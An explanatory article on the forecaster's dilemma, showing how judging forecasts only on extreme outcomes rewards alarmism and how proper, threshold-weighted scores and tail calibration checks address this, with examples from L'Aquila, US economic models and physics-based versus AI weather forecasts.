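# The forecaster's dilemma: why judging forecasts only on extreme events rewards alarmism

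## What goes wrong when forecasts are judged only after a disaster?

The forecaster's dilemma is that honest forecasts look bad and exaggerated ones look good when an audience evaluates only extreme outcomes. If people check old forecasts only after a catastrophe, the forecaster who always predicted catastrophe has the best record. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues named the problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2017). It can arise wherever people care most about rare events, as in meteorology, seismology, finance and economics.

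People noticed this problem long before it was called the forecaster's dilemma. In a 1607 epigram by John Owen, a fool passes for wise because bad advice turned out well, while Cato passes for a fool because careful preparation turned out badly. Jacob Bernoulli referred to those lines in 1713 when he argued that even the most foolish prediction may win praise if a rare event happens to follow. The 2017 paper describes its contribution as more interpretation than new method, and uses the modern theory of forecast evaluation to explain why the mistake is so easy to make.

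The same name has an unrelated use in marketing. Ehrman and Shugan's *The Forecaster's Dilemma* (1995) concerns forecasts that affect whether they can be tested. For example, a low sales forecast may stop a firm from launching a product, and then nobody learns how much it would have sold.

### The crash and the earthquake

After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers looked for people who had predicted it. Lerch and colleagues collected some of the headlines, including "Dr. Doom" in The New York Times, "He told us so" in The Guardian and, about the rest of the profession, "How did economists get it so wrong?" The public believed that the economists who had predicted the crisis were better forecasters. Some of them may have been, though studies of real forecasters give reason for doubt. One correct prediction is not enough to tell, because it does not show how many crises the same person predicted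 that never came. People who judge forecasts only after a disaster see the misses, which are extreme events that nobody forecast, but not the false alarms, which are forecast extreme events that did not happen.

The L'Aquila earthquake is a harsher and less clear-cut example. In early 2009, a swarm of small tremors unsettled the city, in central Italy. A panel of experts met there on 31 March to assess the danger, and on 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Prosecutors charged six scientists and one government official with manslaughter. In October 2012, a court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014 and cut the sentence of the official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, to two years. Italy's Supreme Court upheld both decisions in November 2015, as *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (Physics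 Today, 2015) reported.

The Heidelberg institute HITS, where two of the 2017 paper's authors worked, announced the paper in *The Forecaster's Dilemma* (2017), which describes the scientists as on trial "for not predicting the earthquake". The prosecutor, Fabio Picuti, rejected that description. Hall (2011) reported in *At Fault?*, before the trial, that Picuti accepted that nobody can predict earthquakes. He charged the panel with giving the public "incomplete, imprecise, and contradictory information" and neglecting a legal duty to assess the risk, including the fragility of the old buildings. De Bernardinis had told television viewers that the tremors posed "no danger". A court can reasonably ask whether officials described a risk properly, so the convictions are not clear evidence of the dilemma. Still, the case probably would not have reached court if the swarm had died away.

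Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician in the same city, is a better illustration. He made unofficial earthquake predictions from four home-made radon detectors. According to Hall, he had made two false forecasts, yet after the earthquake The Guardian called him "The Man Who Predicted An Earthquake". The Italian government asked a panel of foreign and Italian geoscientists, the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting for Civil Protection, what science could offer. In *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2009), the panel found no short-term method of predicting large earthquakes that was both reliable and skilful. It also made a criticism close to the forecaster's dilemma. Researchers studying supposed warning signs, including radon, often fail to record how the signal behaves when no earthquake follows, so nobody knows the rate of false alarms.

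An honest forecast that spring would have given a low probability of a major earthquake. Giuseppe Grandori and colleagues had studied swarms in three other Italian localities and concluded that a major earthquake follows a medium-sized shock within several days about 2 per cent of the time. Grandori thought the same was probably true around L'Aquila. A forecaster who said 2 per cent after every such shock would be right in the long run, but would look foolish to people who remembered only the forecast made before a major earthquake.

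### Scoring a forecast

A point forecast gives a single value, such as a high of 21 degrees tomorrow. A probabilistic forecast gives probabilities for the possible outcomes, such as a 10 per cent chance of rain and a 90 per cent chance of none. Probabilistic forecasts are right in the long run if they have good calibration. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) defines this as events with a stated probability *p* occurring with relative frequency *p*, so rain should fall on about ten of every hundred days for which the forecast was 10 per cent.

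Calibration is a property of a whole set of forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of rain on each of 100 days and it rains on ten of them, the forecasts are well calibrated, but they look far too low to anyone who checks only the ten wet days.

Calibration is also not enough to identify a good forecaster, since someone who quotes the long-run average every morning is calibrated too. Statisticians therefore compare forecasters with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a probabilistic forecast and the actual outcome into a penalty, so lower scores are better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability of an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 10 per cent forecast of rain scores 0.81 if it rains and 0.01 if it stays dry. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened,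 which for the same forecast is 2.30 if it rains and 0.11 if it stays dry. For a numerical outcome such as temperature, the logarithmic score uses the probability density, the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the value that occurred.

Both rules are proper, meaning that a forecaster's expected penalty is lowest when they report what they believe. Suppose someone believes the chance of rain is 10 per cent. Reporting 10 per cent gives an expected Brier score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.09. Reporting 50 per cent raises it to 0.25, and reporting zero raises it to 0.10. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) write in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that proper scoring rules encourage forecasters to assess carefully and to be honest.

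### What a partial count rewards

That encouragement depends on counting every case. Suppose two of 100 swarms end in a major earthquake, matching Grandori's 2 per cent. An honest forecaster says 2 per cent each time, and an alarmist says 100 per cent. Over all 100 swarms, the honest forecaster's average Brier score is about 0.02 and the alarmist's is 0.98. An average over only the extreme cases, here the two swarms that ended in disaster, is called a restricted score. On this score the honest forecaster gets 0.96 and the alarmist gets 0, the best possible score. The penalty for reporting a probability *q* in these cases is (1 − *q*)², so reporting 100 per cent minimises it whatever the forecaster believes.

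An evaluator might keep the quiet years and merely let the disasters count for more, on the ground that they do more harm. The incentive survives in a milder form. Suppose a disaster year counts *w* times as much as a quiet one, and a forecaster who believes the probability is *p* reports *q*. The expected penalty under the Brier score is

*wp*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

and setting its derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives the best report:

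*q* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

If *w* is 1, the best report is the honest one, *p*. If *p* is 1 per cent and *w* is 99, the best report is 50 per cent, which has an expected weighted penalty of about 0.50, compared with 0.97 for the honest report of 1 per cent. A reader who knew *w* could work backwards from the 50 per cent to the 1 per cent, but nobody states *w* in public debate. When only disasters count, even a reader who knows the rule cannot recover the forecaster's belief, because every belief leads to the same report of 100 per cent.

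The result is general. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, showed that a proper score stops being proper once an evaluator multiplies it by a weight *w*(*y*) that varies with the outcome *y*. If the forecaster's true belief has density *g*, the report that minimises the expected penalty has density

*f*(*y*) = *w*(*y*)*g*(*y*) / ∫ *w*(*z*)*g*(*z*) d*z*

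The best report is the forecaster's belief times the weight, rescaled so that the total probability is 1. The yes/no formula is the case with two outcomes.

The logarithmic score makes the reason easy to see. The expected weighted penalty for reporting a density *f* is

−∫ *w*(*y*)*g*(*y*) log *f*(*y*) d*y*

Write *c* for the integral of *w*(*y*)*g*(*y*), and *h*(*y*) for *w*(*y*)*g*(*y*)/*c*. Then *h* is itself a probability density, and the penalty becomes

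*c* × (−∫ *h*(*y*) log *f*(*y*) d*y*)

The report doesn't affect *c*, and the rest of the expression is the ordinary expected logarithmic score of a person who believes *h*. Because the logarithmic score is proper, the best report is *h*. (The logarithmic score is proper because log *x* ≤ *x* − 1. Putting *f*/*h* in place of *x* and averaging over *h* shows that the average of log(*f*/*h*) cannot exceed zero, so no *f* can have a higher expected score than *h*.) With the weight, then, a person who believes *g* does best by reporting *h*, as a person who believes *h* would without it. The same substitution of *h* for *g* works for any other proper score.

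Scoring only the extreme cases ranks forecasters in the same order as giving every extreme outcome a weight of 1 and every other outcome a weight of 0. If 50 cases in 1,000 are extreme, the weighted average divides the sum of those 50 penalties by 1,000, and the restricted score divides the same sum by 50. The restricted score is twenty times the weighted average for every forecaster, so the order is the same. The theorem therefore applies to newspaper readers who remember only the crash, and also to some researchers. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) cites recent studies that scored only the cases in which an extreme occurred. Under such a test, the best report is the forecaster's belief cut off at the threshold, with no probability on ordinary outcomes. Threshold-weighted scores stress extremes while still counting every case, and they avoid this problem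 by putting the weight elsewhere in the formula.

In the talk *Forecaster's dilemma*, Lerch (2016) shows that under the restricted logarithmic score, a forecast with a higher density everywhere above the threshold beats its rival whatever the true distribution is. In his example, 10,000 outcomes are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Alice forecasts exactly that curve. Bob forecasts a curve of the same shape centred on 4, a value that the outcomes almost never reach. Over all the outcomes, Alice's average logarithmic score is 1.42 and Bob's is 9.36, where lower is better. Over the ten largest outcomes, Alice's is 6.29 and Bob's is 1.21.

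### A simulated extremist

Bob ignores the evidence entirely. The simulation in the 2017 paper instead includes a forecaster who knows everything that can be predicted about the outcome and then exaggerates. Each outcome *Y* is the sum of a predictable part, μ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3, and unpredictable noise with variance 2/3. Overall, the outcomes follow the standard normal distribution.

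Three forecasters issue point forecasts. The perfect forecaster knows μ and reports it. The unconditional forecaster knows only the overall distribution and always forecasts 0. The extremist knows μ but reports μ + 2.5. Lerch and colleagues drew 10,000 outcomes and computed each forecaster's mean squared error, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, both for all outcomes and for only those above 1.64, the highest 5 per cent. They also replaced each point forecast with a bell curve centred on it and computed logarithmic scores.

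| Forecast | Value reported | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, above 1.64 | Logarithmic score, all cases | Logarithmic score, above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | μ | 0.67 | 2.12 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | μ + 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is far behind on both measures across all cases but leads on both when only cases above 1.64 are counted, so point forecasts are not the cause of the problem.

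The perfect forecaster loses because an extreme outcome is usually partly predictable and partly luck. The predictable part supplies a third of the variance, so among all the cases that ended at some value *y*, the perfect forecast averaged only *y*/3. An outcome of 2.4 typically followed a forecast of about 0.8, and the other 1.6 was unpredictable noise. The perfect forecast was then 1.6 too low, while the extremist's 3.3 was only 0.9 too high. On average, the extremist has the smaller error at every outcome above 1.875, which includes most of the highest 5 per cent.

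Among all the cases in which the perfect forecaster said 0.8, the outcomes averaged 0.8. The forecast is therefore unbiased when an evaluator groups cases by what the forecaster said, but it appears biased when the evaluator groups them by what happened. Lerch and colleagues conclude that the first grouping is sound and the second should be avoided. For earthquakes, an evaluator can fairly ask how often a disaster followed a warning of a 2 per cent chance, but not look only at what the forecaster had said before each disaster. They describe the dilemma as an extreme form of hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were.

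A forecaster could exploit the restricted score even more than the extremist does. Outcomes above 1.64 average about 2.06 in this set-up. A forecaster who always predicted 2.06, without knowing anything about μ, would have an expected squared error of about 0.14 on those outcomes, compared with roughly 2.1 for the perfect forecaster. Over all cases, their expected squared error would be about 5.2, worse than if they had always predicted 0.

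### Why weak predictability matters

The size of the effect depends on how much luck there is. If the noise has variance σ² (2/3 above) and the signal has the remaining 1 − σ², then among cases with outcome *y*, the perfect forecast is too low by σ²*y* on average. When σ² is only 0.1, an outcome of 2.4 typically follows a forecast of about 2.2. Adding 2.5 to that forecast would make it much less accurate, even when only extreme cases are judged.

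Lerch and colleagues repeated the simulation with probabilistic forecasts across the range of σ and found that the extremist wins the restricted comparison only when σ is large enough. (Predictability decreases as σ increases, as the paper's definitions and graphs show, although one sentence in their paper states the opposite.) For squared error, the extremist starts to win when σ² is about 0.61, so the published example, at 0.67, is not far above that threshold.

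The exaggeration that scores best gets smaller as noise falls. In this set-up the best constant to add is about 2.06 times σ², or 1.4 when σ² is 2/3 and 0.2 when it is 0.1. The extremist therefore loses when the signal is strong. Shading a forecast upwards then brings only a slight gain, which disappears when there is no noise.

Lerch and colleagues suggest macroeconomic and seismological predictions as key examples of weak predictability. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting for Civil Protection observed that short-term earthquake probabilities can vary by orders of magnitude but typically stay low in absolute terms. Thomas Jordan, who chaired the commission, told Hall that a medium-sized shock in a swarm can raise the risk of a major earthquake a hundredfold or more. If the risk was one in ten thousand beforehand, a forecaster who correctly reports a hundredfold rise still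 gives a probability of only 1 per cent. After an earthquake, that forecast sounds much like a prediction that there would not be one.

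## How can a score stress extremes without rewarding exaggeration?

The basic remedy, and arguably the only one according to Lerch and colleagues, is to score every case, including those in which no extreme event occurred. Evaluators can still emphasize extremes if they group cases by what the forecaster said or give extra weight to thresholds chosen in advance.

### Grouping by forecast

A shop may want to know whether its sales forecasts are as reliable for popular goods as for slow-selling ones. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, imagines a supermarket with about 10,000 items and a forecast of average daily sales for each. Tichy assumes the forecasts are right, so any apparent bias must come from the method of checking. Many people would group the items by how many were sold and then look up their forecasts. In the group that sold none, every forecast would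 be too high, because all the forecasts were above zero.

The opposite happens among the best sellers, where even good forecasts look too low. Suppose half the items sell one a day on average and the other half sell five, with the usual random variation for counts, and each item's forecast equals its average. Nearly all the items that sold ten today come from the faster half, so their forecasts averaged about 5 and look far too low. Yet average sales across all the items in each half matched the forecast. The fair check is therefore to group items by forecast and compare each group's average sales with that forecast.

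Grouping by forecast also reveals errors that don't show up in an overall average. If someone shuffled the forecasts among the items, the average forecast would still match average sales, but items forecast to sell 5 would sell only about 3 on average. However, someone who forecast 3 for every item would pass this or any other calibration check, so evaluators still need a score.

### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

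Suppose a river has a 5 per cent chance of flooding each year. A forecaster who always says 5 per cent has an expected Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.0475, and one who always says 90 per cent has 0.77. In flood years alone, the second forecaster wins, by 0.01 to 0.9025. An evaluator who cares about floods could multiply every year's score by ten, and the honest forecaster would still win overall, by 0.475 to 7.7. Weighting can reward exaggeration only when the multiplier depends on whether the river flooded.

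For a numerical outcome, such as the height of the river, an evaluator can compute a Brier score at every possible threshold. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds them up:

CRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*

Here *y* is the outcome, *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than *z*, and 1{*y* ≤ *z*} equals 1 if the outcome was no higher than *z* and 0 otherwise. The threshold-weighted version, which Gneiting and Ranjan introduced, includes a weight:

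twCRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ *w*(*z*)(*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*

To stress high values, the evaluator can set *w*(*z*) to 1 for every threshold from some level *r* upwards and to 0 below it.

This score stays proper because the weight depends on the threshold *z*, not the outcome *y*. At each threshold, the honest probability minimises the expected Brier score, and multiplying by a fixed positive number doesn't change that, so the honest forecast also minimises the expected sum. If the river stays below *r*, the penalty is the integral of (1 − *F*(*z*))² over all thresholds above *r*. This is zero only if the forecaster gave a flood no probability, so an alarmist receives a large penalty in every year without a flood.

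The censored likelihood score adapts the logarithmic score in a similar way. For a forecast with density *f*, write *b* for 1 minus the integral of *w*(*z*)*f*(*z*) over all *z*. The score is then

CSL(*F*, *y*) = −*w*(*y*) log *f*(*y*) − (1 − *w*(*y*)) log *b*

With the same all-or-nothing weight, the penalty for an outcome above *r* is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at that value. For an outcome below *r*, it is minus the logarithm of the total probability the forecast gave to staying below *r*. This second term keeps the score proper even though the weight depends on the outcome, because moving probability above *r* increases the penalty whenever the outcome falls below *r*. The related conditional likelihood score is also proper, but it depends only on the shape of the forecast above *r*, so a forecaster could double every probability there without changing their score.

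Lerch and colleagues applied these scores to the perfect, unconditional and extremist forecasters of their simulation, again with a threshold of 1.64.

| Forecast | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, cases above 1.64 only | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Censored likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 | 0.164 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 | 0.204 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 | 2.205 |

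The extremist wins on the restricted CRPS but loses on every other score, with a threshold-weighted CRPS about thirty times the perfect forecaster's. But that threshold-weighted score barely separates the perfect forecaster from the unconditional one, who knows nothing about the individual case. A weight that rises smoothly around 1.64 separates them better (0.053 for the perfect forecaster and 0.062 for the unconditional one) because it also gives some weight to lower thresholds.

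### Can weighted scores find the better forecaster?

A proper score favours the honest forecaster on average, but luck can put someone else ahead in a short record. Economists often use the Diebold-Mariano test, which checks whether the gap between two forecasters' average scores is larger than chance would explain. Lerch and colleagues asked whether weighted scores make such tests more likely to detect the better forecaster.

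A theorem that Neyman and Pearson published in 1933 suggests that they often do not. Suppose the data come from one of two known distributions, with densities *f*₀ and *f*₁. Among all tests with the same risk of wrongly rejecting *f*₀, the most powerful one rejects it when

Σ log *f*₁(*y*) − Σ log *f*₀(*y*)

is large enough. This is the gap between the two forecasters' total logarithmic scores, without any weights. If one of the forecasters is exactly right, a weighted score can therefore only discard useful evidence, since ordinary outcomes also help to show which distribution is correct. In simulations that compared a normal distribution with a heavier-tailed one, the unweighted logarithmic score had much higher power than the weighted scores when the threshold was far out in the tail.

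The theorem does not cover comparisons between two wrong forecasts, so Lerch and colleagues simulated these using samples of 100 outcomes. They used a normal distribution, a version with a heavier upper tail, and an equal mixture of the two. When the truth was normal, the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood score favoured the mixture over the heavy-tailed forecast more reliably as the threshold rose. When the truth was heavy-tailed, the mixture should have beaten the normal forecast, but at high thresholds these scores almost never identified it as better and increasingly favoured the normal forecast. Garratt (2016) remarked in *Discussion of "Forecasters's Dilemma"* that an evaluator would presumably not want this loss of power under a heavy-tailed truth.

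Holzmann and Klar (2016), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, answered an early version of the argument from Neyman and Pearson. An insurer that pays only for winds above a certain speed may accept any forecast distribution that is correct above that speed, even if it is badly wrong below. Holzmann and Klar proved that the best test for this purpose uses the difference in censored likelihood scores. They added that the simulations with two wrong forecasters could not show the benefit of weighted scores, because all the distributions were correct in the lower half, which those scores ignored.

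Weighted scores help someone choose between imperfect forecasters with different strengths, but they cannot make up for a shortage of extreme events.

### A bias towards complacency

The heavy-tailed simulation went wrong because few or no outcomes crossed the highest thresholds. If *r* lies above everything observed, every case adds a penalty for probability placed above *r*, so the forecaster who placed the least probability there gets the best score, whatever the true risk.

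Suppose a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and one forecaster says so while another says it is impossible. There is about a 90 per cent chance that a century will pass without the disaster, in which case the honest forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.000001 and the complacent one has a perfect 0. If the disaster happens once, the honest forecaster has the better score, 0.00998 against 0.01. The Brier score is still proper, but the complacent forecaster will usually score better over a century. Under the logarithmic score, the complacent forecaster would receive an infinite penalty after a disaster, but would also rank first until then.

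*Ensemble verification and extreme events* (Ferro, 2017) describes a related problem. A forecaster who always gives an event its true frequency *p* has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which approaches zero as the event becomes rarer. Because lower Brier scores are better, scores for very rare events look excellent, and telling good forecasters from bad ones can take a lot of data.

Weather centres face a further version of the problem because they run a model many times and use the share of runs with a storm as its probability. If the storm has a 1 per cent chance and the centre uses 50 runs, a system that never produces the storm gets the best (lowest) expected Brier score. Random variation in the share adds about 0.0002 to the expected score of a system that simulates the storm with the correct probability, whereas always forecasting zero adds only 0.0001. Ferro recommends subtracting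 *q*(1 − *q*)/(*m* − 1) from the Brier score, where *q* is the share and *m* the number of runs.

### Why scores cannot assess the far tail

More data would ease these problems but would not remove one limit on scoring. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) shows that no score elicits the extreme value index, which for heavy-tailed distributions describes how slowly the probability of ever larger outcomes falls. A score elicits a feature of a distribution if reporting the feature's true value, and no other, gives the lowest expected penalty. Squared error elicits the mean, for example.

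No score can elicit the index of a distribution's tail. If a distribution with an index of 0.1 is mixed with a heavier-tailed one with an index of 0.5, the mixture has an index of 0.5 however small the heavier one's share, because the heavier part dominates far enough out. A score that elicited the index would therefore have to favour a report of 0.5 for every such mixture. But the expected penalty under the mixture is a weighted average of the expected penalties under its two parts. When the heavier part's share is tiny, the average depends almost entirely on the lighter part, so a report of 0.1 has the lower expected penalty.

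Asking for the whole distribution does not solve the problem. Brehmer and Strokorb proved that, for any proper score, a forecast with too heavy a tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. For example, if outcomes follow the standard normal distribution, a forecaster could give a weight of one millionth to a heavier-tailed Student's *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom and the remaining weight to the true distribution. This forecast overstates the probability of an outcome above 10 by a factor of more than ten trillion, yet its expected CRPS is less than a trillionth worse than that of the perfect forecast.

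The result is narrower than the paper's title may suggest, because it concerns only how a distribution behaves in the limit, beyond any particular threshold. Given enough data, the Brier score can still assess forecasts of the probability that a river will exceed six metres. Brehmer and Strokorb also note that users often want something less extreme than the index, such as a high quantile or the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, which scores can assess better. The result matters most to people who extrapolate from moderate events to ones that nobody has observed.

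### Checking the tail separately

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that combining several scores does not remove the limit. They propose a direct, two-part check of whether forecasts are calibrated for extremes.

One part concerns occurrence. The evaluator divides the number of outcomes above a high threshold *t* by the sum of all the forecast probabilities of exceeding it. The ratio should be close to 1. The other part concerns severity. For each outcome *y* above *t*, the evaluator computes

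(*F*(*y*) − *F*(*t*)) / (1 − *F*(*t*))

which is the share of the forecast's probability above *t* that lay between *t* and the outcome. Over many extreme cases, these shares should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 1, the extremes were worse than the forecasts implied, and the tail is too light.

An evaluator needs both the severity check and the occurrence ratio. The severity check uses only extreme cases, so a forecaster who doubled the probability of every outcome above *t* would still pass it, but their occurrence ratio would be 0.5. A forecaster who predicted the right number of extremes overall but expected them on the wrong days would have an occurrence ratio of 1 but fail the severity check.

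Allen and colleagues tested the method on 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts from 112 stations in central Europe. They compared two statistical corrections of the same weather model, one using a logistic distribution and the other a generalised extreme value distribution, which is designed for extremes. The logistic version had a CRPS about 1 per cent better and would have looked reliable on standard checks, but its tail was much too light. The extreme value version was far better calibrated for heavy rain, though not perfectly at every threshold.

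Tail calibration therefore adds information that a score can miss, but like ordinary calibration, it cannot replace scores. The method needs enough outcomes above *t*, so it cannot test forecasts of a disaster that has never happened. *Tail calibration* does not solve this shortage of data, and *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still lists hidden tail errors and the need for large samples as limitations.

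### Training models to forecast extremes

Forecasting models learn by minimising a score on past data, so a bad score can produce exaggerated forecasts even if nobody intends it. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues showed this in *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024), using wind forecasts for 124 British stations. They trained one model on the ordinary CRPS and another on a CRPS multiplied by a weight that rose with the observed wind speed. The second model's CRPS was 26.3 per cent better on the windiest cases alone, but its Brier score for predicting whether such winds would occur was 18 per cent worse over all cases, because it forecast them far too often.

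Training on the threshold-weighted CRPS avoids that incentive and improved the forecasts of extremes, but it made forecasts of ordinary winds worse. Hakvoort, François and colleagues (2025) found a strong trade-off of the same kind in linear models for the Netherlands, even after tuning the weight, in *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules*. The trade-off arises because the models are too simple to match the true distribution everywhere. With enough data, a model that could match it would reach the same answer under any strictly proper score, meaning a score that only the true distribution minimises.

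Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, instead added a penalty for poor tail calibration to the CRPS. In their simplest model, this reduced the tail error by 65 per cent but increased the overall calibration error, which had started low, by 187 per cent. Adding the threshold-weighted CRPS gave a smaller trade-off, improving tail calibration by 45 per cent and worsening overall calibration by 14 per cent. When they penalised errors in severity but not in occurrence, every other measure became much worse, which they compare to the forecaster's dilemma.

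They also trained the same neural network 100 times on the ordinary CRPS, with different random starting points. The versions had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration, but some were fairly well calibrated for extreme winds and others were badly miscalibrated. CRPS alone would have given little indication of which were which.

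## Does the choice of score change who looks best in practice?

The choice of score changed the ranking of forecasters in a study of the US economy and in several comparisons of weather models. Some evidence, though from a short record, also suggests that people who predict extremes correctly are less accurate overall.

### Four models of the US economy

Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models that forecast US GDP growth and inflation for each quarter from the start of 1985 to mid-2011. The simplest, an autoregression (AR), predicts a variable from its own recent values and assumes that random shocks are always of a similar size. AR-TVP-SV lets the model's parameters and the size of the shocks change over time. VAR and VAR-TVP-SV extend these two models to forecast GDP growth, inflation, unemployment and a short-term interest rate together. Each forecast used only the data available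 at the time.

A quarter counted as extreme for GDP if growth was below 0.1 per cent, and for inflation if prices rose by more than 0.98 per cent. Each definition covered about 10 per cent of quarters. The table gives the CRPS for forecasts of the current quarter, which the paper calls one-quarter-ahead forecasts.

| Model | GDP, all quarters | GDP, extreme quarters only | GDP, threshold-weighted | Inflation, all quarters | Inflation, extreme quarters only | Inflation, threshold-weighted |
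|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 0.330 | 0.654 | 0.062 | 0.167 | 0.214 | 0.026 |
| AR-TVP-SV | 0.292 | 0.659 | 0.052 | 0.143 | 0.236 | 0.018 |
| VAR | 0.385 | 0.827 | 0.062 | 0.170 | 0.203 | 0.026 |
| VAR-TVP-SV | 0.359 | 0.798 | 0.059 | 0.162 | 0.302 | 0.022 |

AR-TVP-SV is the best model over all quarters, loses first place when only extreme quarters count, and regains it under the threshold-weighted CRPS. For GDP, its loss in extreme quarters is only 0.005 over about ten quarters, which could easily be chance. The logarithmic score shows a clearer reversal. In extreme quarters, AR scores 1.63 and AR-TVP-SV a worse 2.02, and for forecasts four quarters ahead AR-TVP-SV is the worst of the four models, at 3.32. For inflation, AR-TVP-SV loses its lead in extreme quarters in all four comparisons. According to the paper's text, AR is then the best model, but in the paper's table VAR ranks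 first in three of the four.

None of these models was built to exaggerate, but the versions with constant shocks generally had wider prediction intervals, which probably explains their success in extreme quarters. A needlessly wide forecast gives extreme outcomes more probability, and it scores worse mainly in ordinary quarters, which the restricted score leaves out.

The restricted scores also made all four models look better at forecasting inflation four quarters ahead than in the current quarter. AR-TVP-SV, for example, scored 0.236 for the current quarter and 0.179 for four quarters ahead, where lower is better. More recent information should not make forecasts worse. The longer-range forecasts may have been too high, which would help in quarters when inflation was high. Under the threshold-weighted CRPS, no model did better at the longer range.

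The ordinary scores gave fairly strong evidence that AR-TVP-SV outperformed AR. In seven of eight comparisons, the Diebold-Mariano test gave a *p*-value of 0.06 or less, so chance alone would seldom produce so large a gap. The threshold-weighted CRPS restored this ranking, but with weaker evidence, since its *p*-values were generally larger.

### Economists who predicted an extreme

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that an accurate prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They derived this from a formal model of forecasting, then tested it in two laboratory experiments and on the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists. People who use all the available information seldom predict extremes, because extremes are rare. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang believes people who overreact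 to signals predict extremes more often.

Suppose outcomes follow the standard normal distribution, and forecasters see a signal equal to the outcome plus random error with a variance of 2. The best forecast is a third of the signal, which sensible forecasters report, but others overreact and report the whole signal. In 1,000 cases, about 23 outcomes are above 2. A forecaster who overreacts predicts a value above 2 in about 14 of those cases, and a sensible forecaster in almost none. However, the forecaster who overreacts also makes about 110 wrong predictions of a value above 2, and has a mean squared error of 2 across all cases, compared with 0.67 for the sensible forecaster. If the two types were equally common, about 99 per cent of the correct predictions above 2 would come from forecasters who overreact.

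The survey data also showed that forecasters who did better on extreme outcomes tended to do worse over all outcomes. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, one of the few economists who correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. He credited a visit to a Californian manufacturer who could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 forecasters. Denrell said that in the laboratory, people who tolerated risk and did not conform made the wildest predictions.

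The survey record runs only from mid-2002 to mid-2005, as the investors' blog Daily Speculations complained. Because the economists were all forecasting the same few numbers, one unexpected rise in inflation could decide who looked good at forecasting extremes, and adding more economists would not add more extreme events. The economists also gave only point forecasts, so one who saw a 20 per cent chance of high inflation had no way to say so. Denrell said that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke. That depends on how many bold predictions the person made, and three years is too short to settle the question.

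In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported a related pattern among experts who gave probabilities for political and other events. As Lerch and colleagues summarise it, experts who "know one big thing" made overly extreme predictions and were less accurate than those who "know many little things". The experts who received more media attention were also less accurate, though the correlation alone doesn't establish why. Journalists may have sought them out because of a past success, as the forecaster's dilemma would suggest, or because confident people make better interviews.

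### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting offers far more data. Traditional models use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change, while AI models learn from decades of past weather. AI models now often do better on average, but researchers disagree about whether they also do better on extremes.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares several AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It defines a record as a value beyond anything seen at the same place in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid cell and time separately.

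Over all cases on land, most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking events alone, HRES beat every AI model at almost all lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it predicts), and the results for 2018 were similar. The AI models forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have trouble extrapolating beyond the weather they learned from.

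The researchers knew that scoring models only on observed records raises the forecaster's dilemma, and wrote that the error on those records should not be the only criterion. One of their other checks compared precision, the share of forecast records that occurred, with recall, the share of observed records that the model forecast. They raised or lowered all of a model's forecasts so that it forecast records more or less often. At the same recall, HRES had higher precision than GraphCast, a leading AI model, for heat, cold and wind. This is better evidence for HRES than the error on records alone, because precision counts false alarms and shifting the forecasts allows for a model that is simply too cautious.

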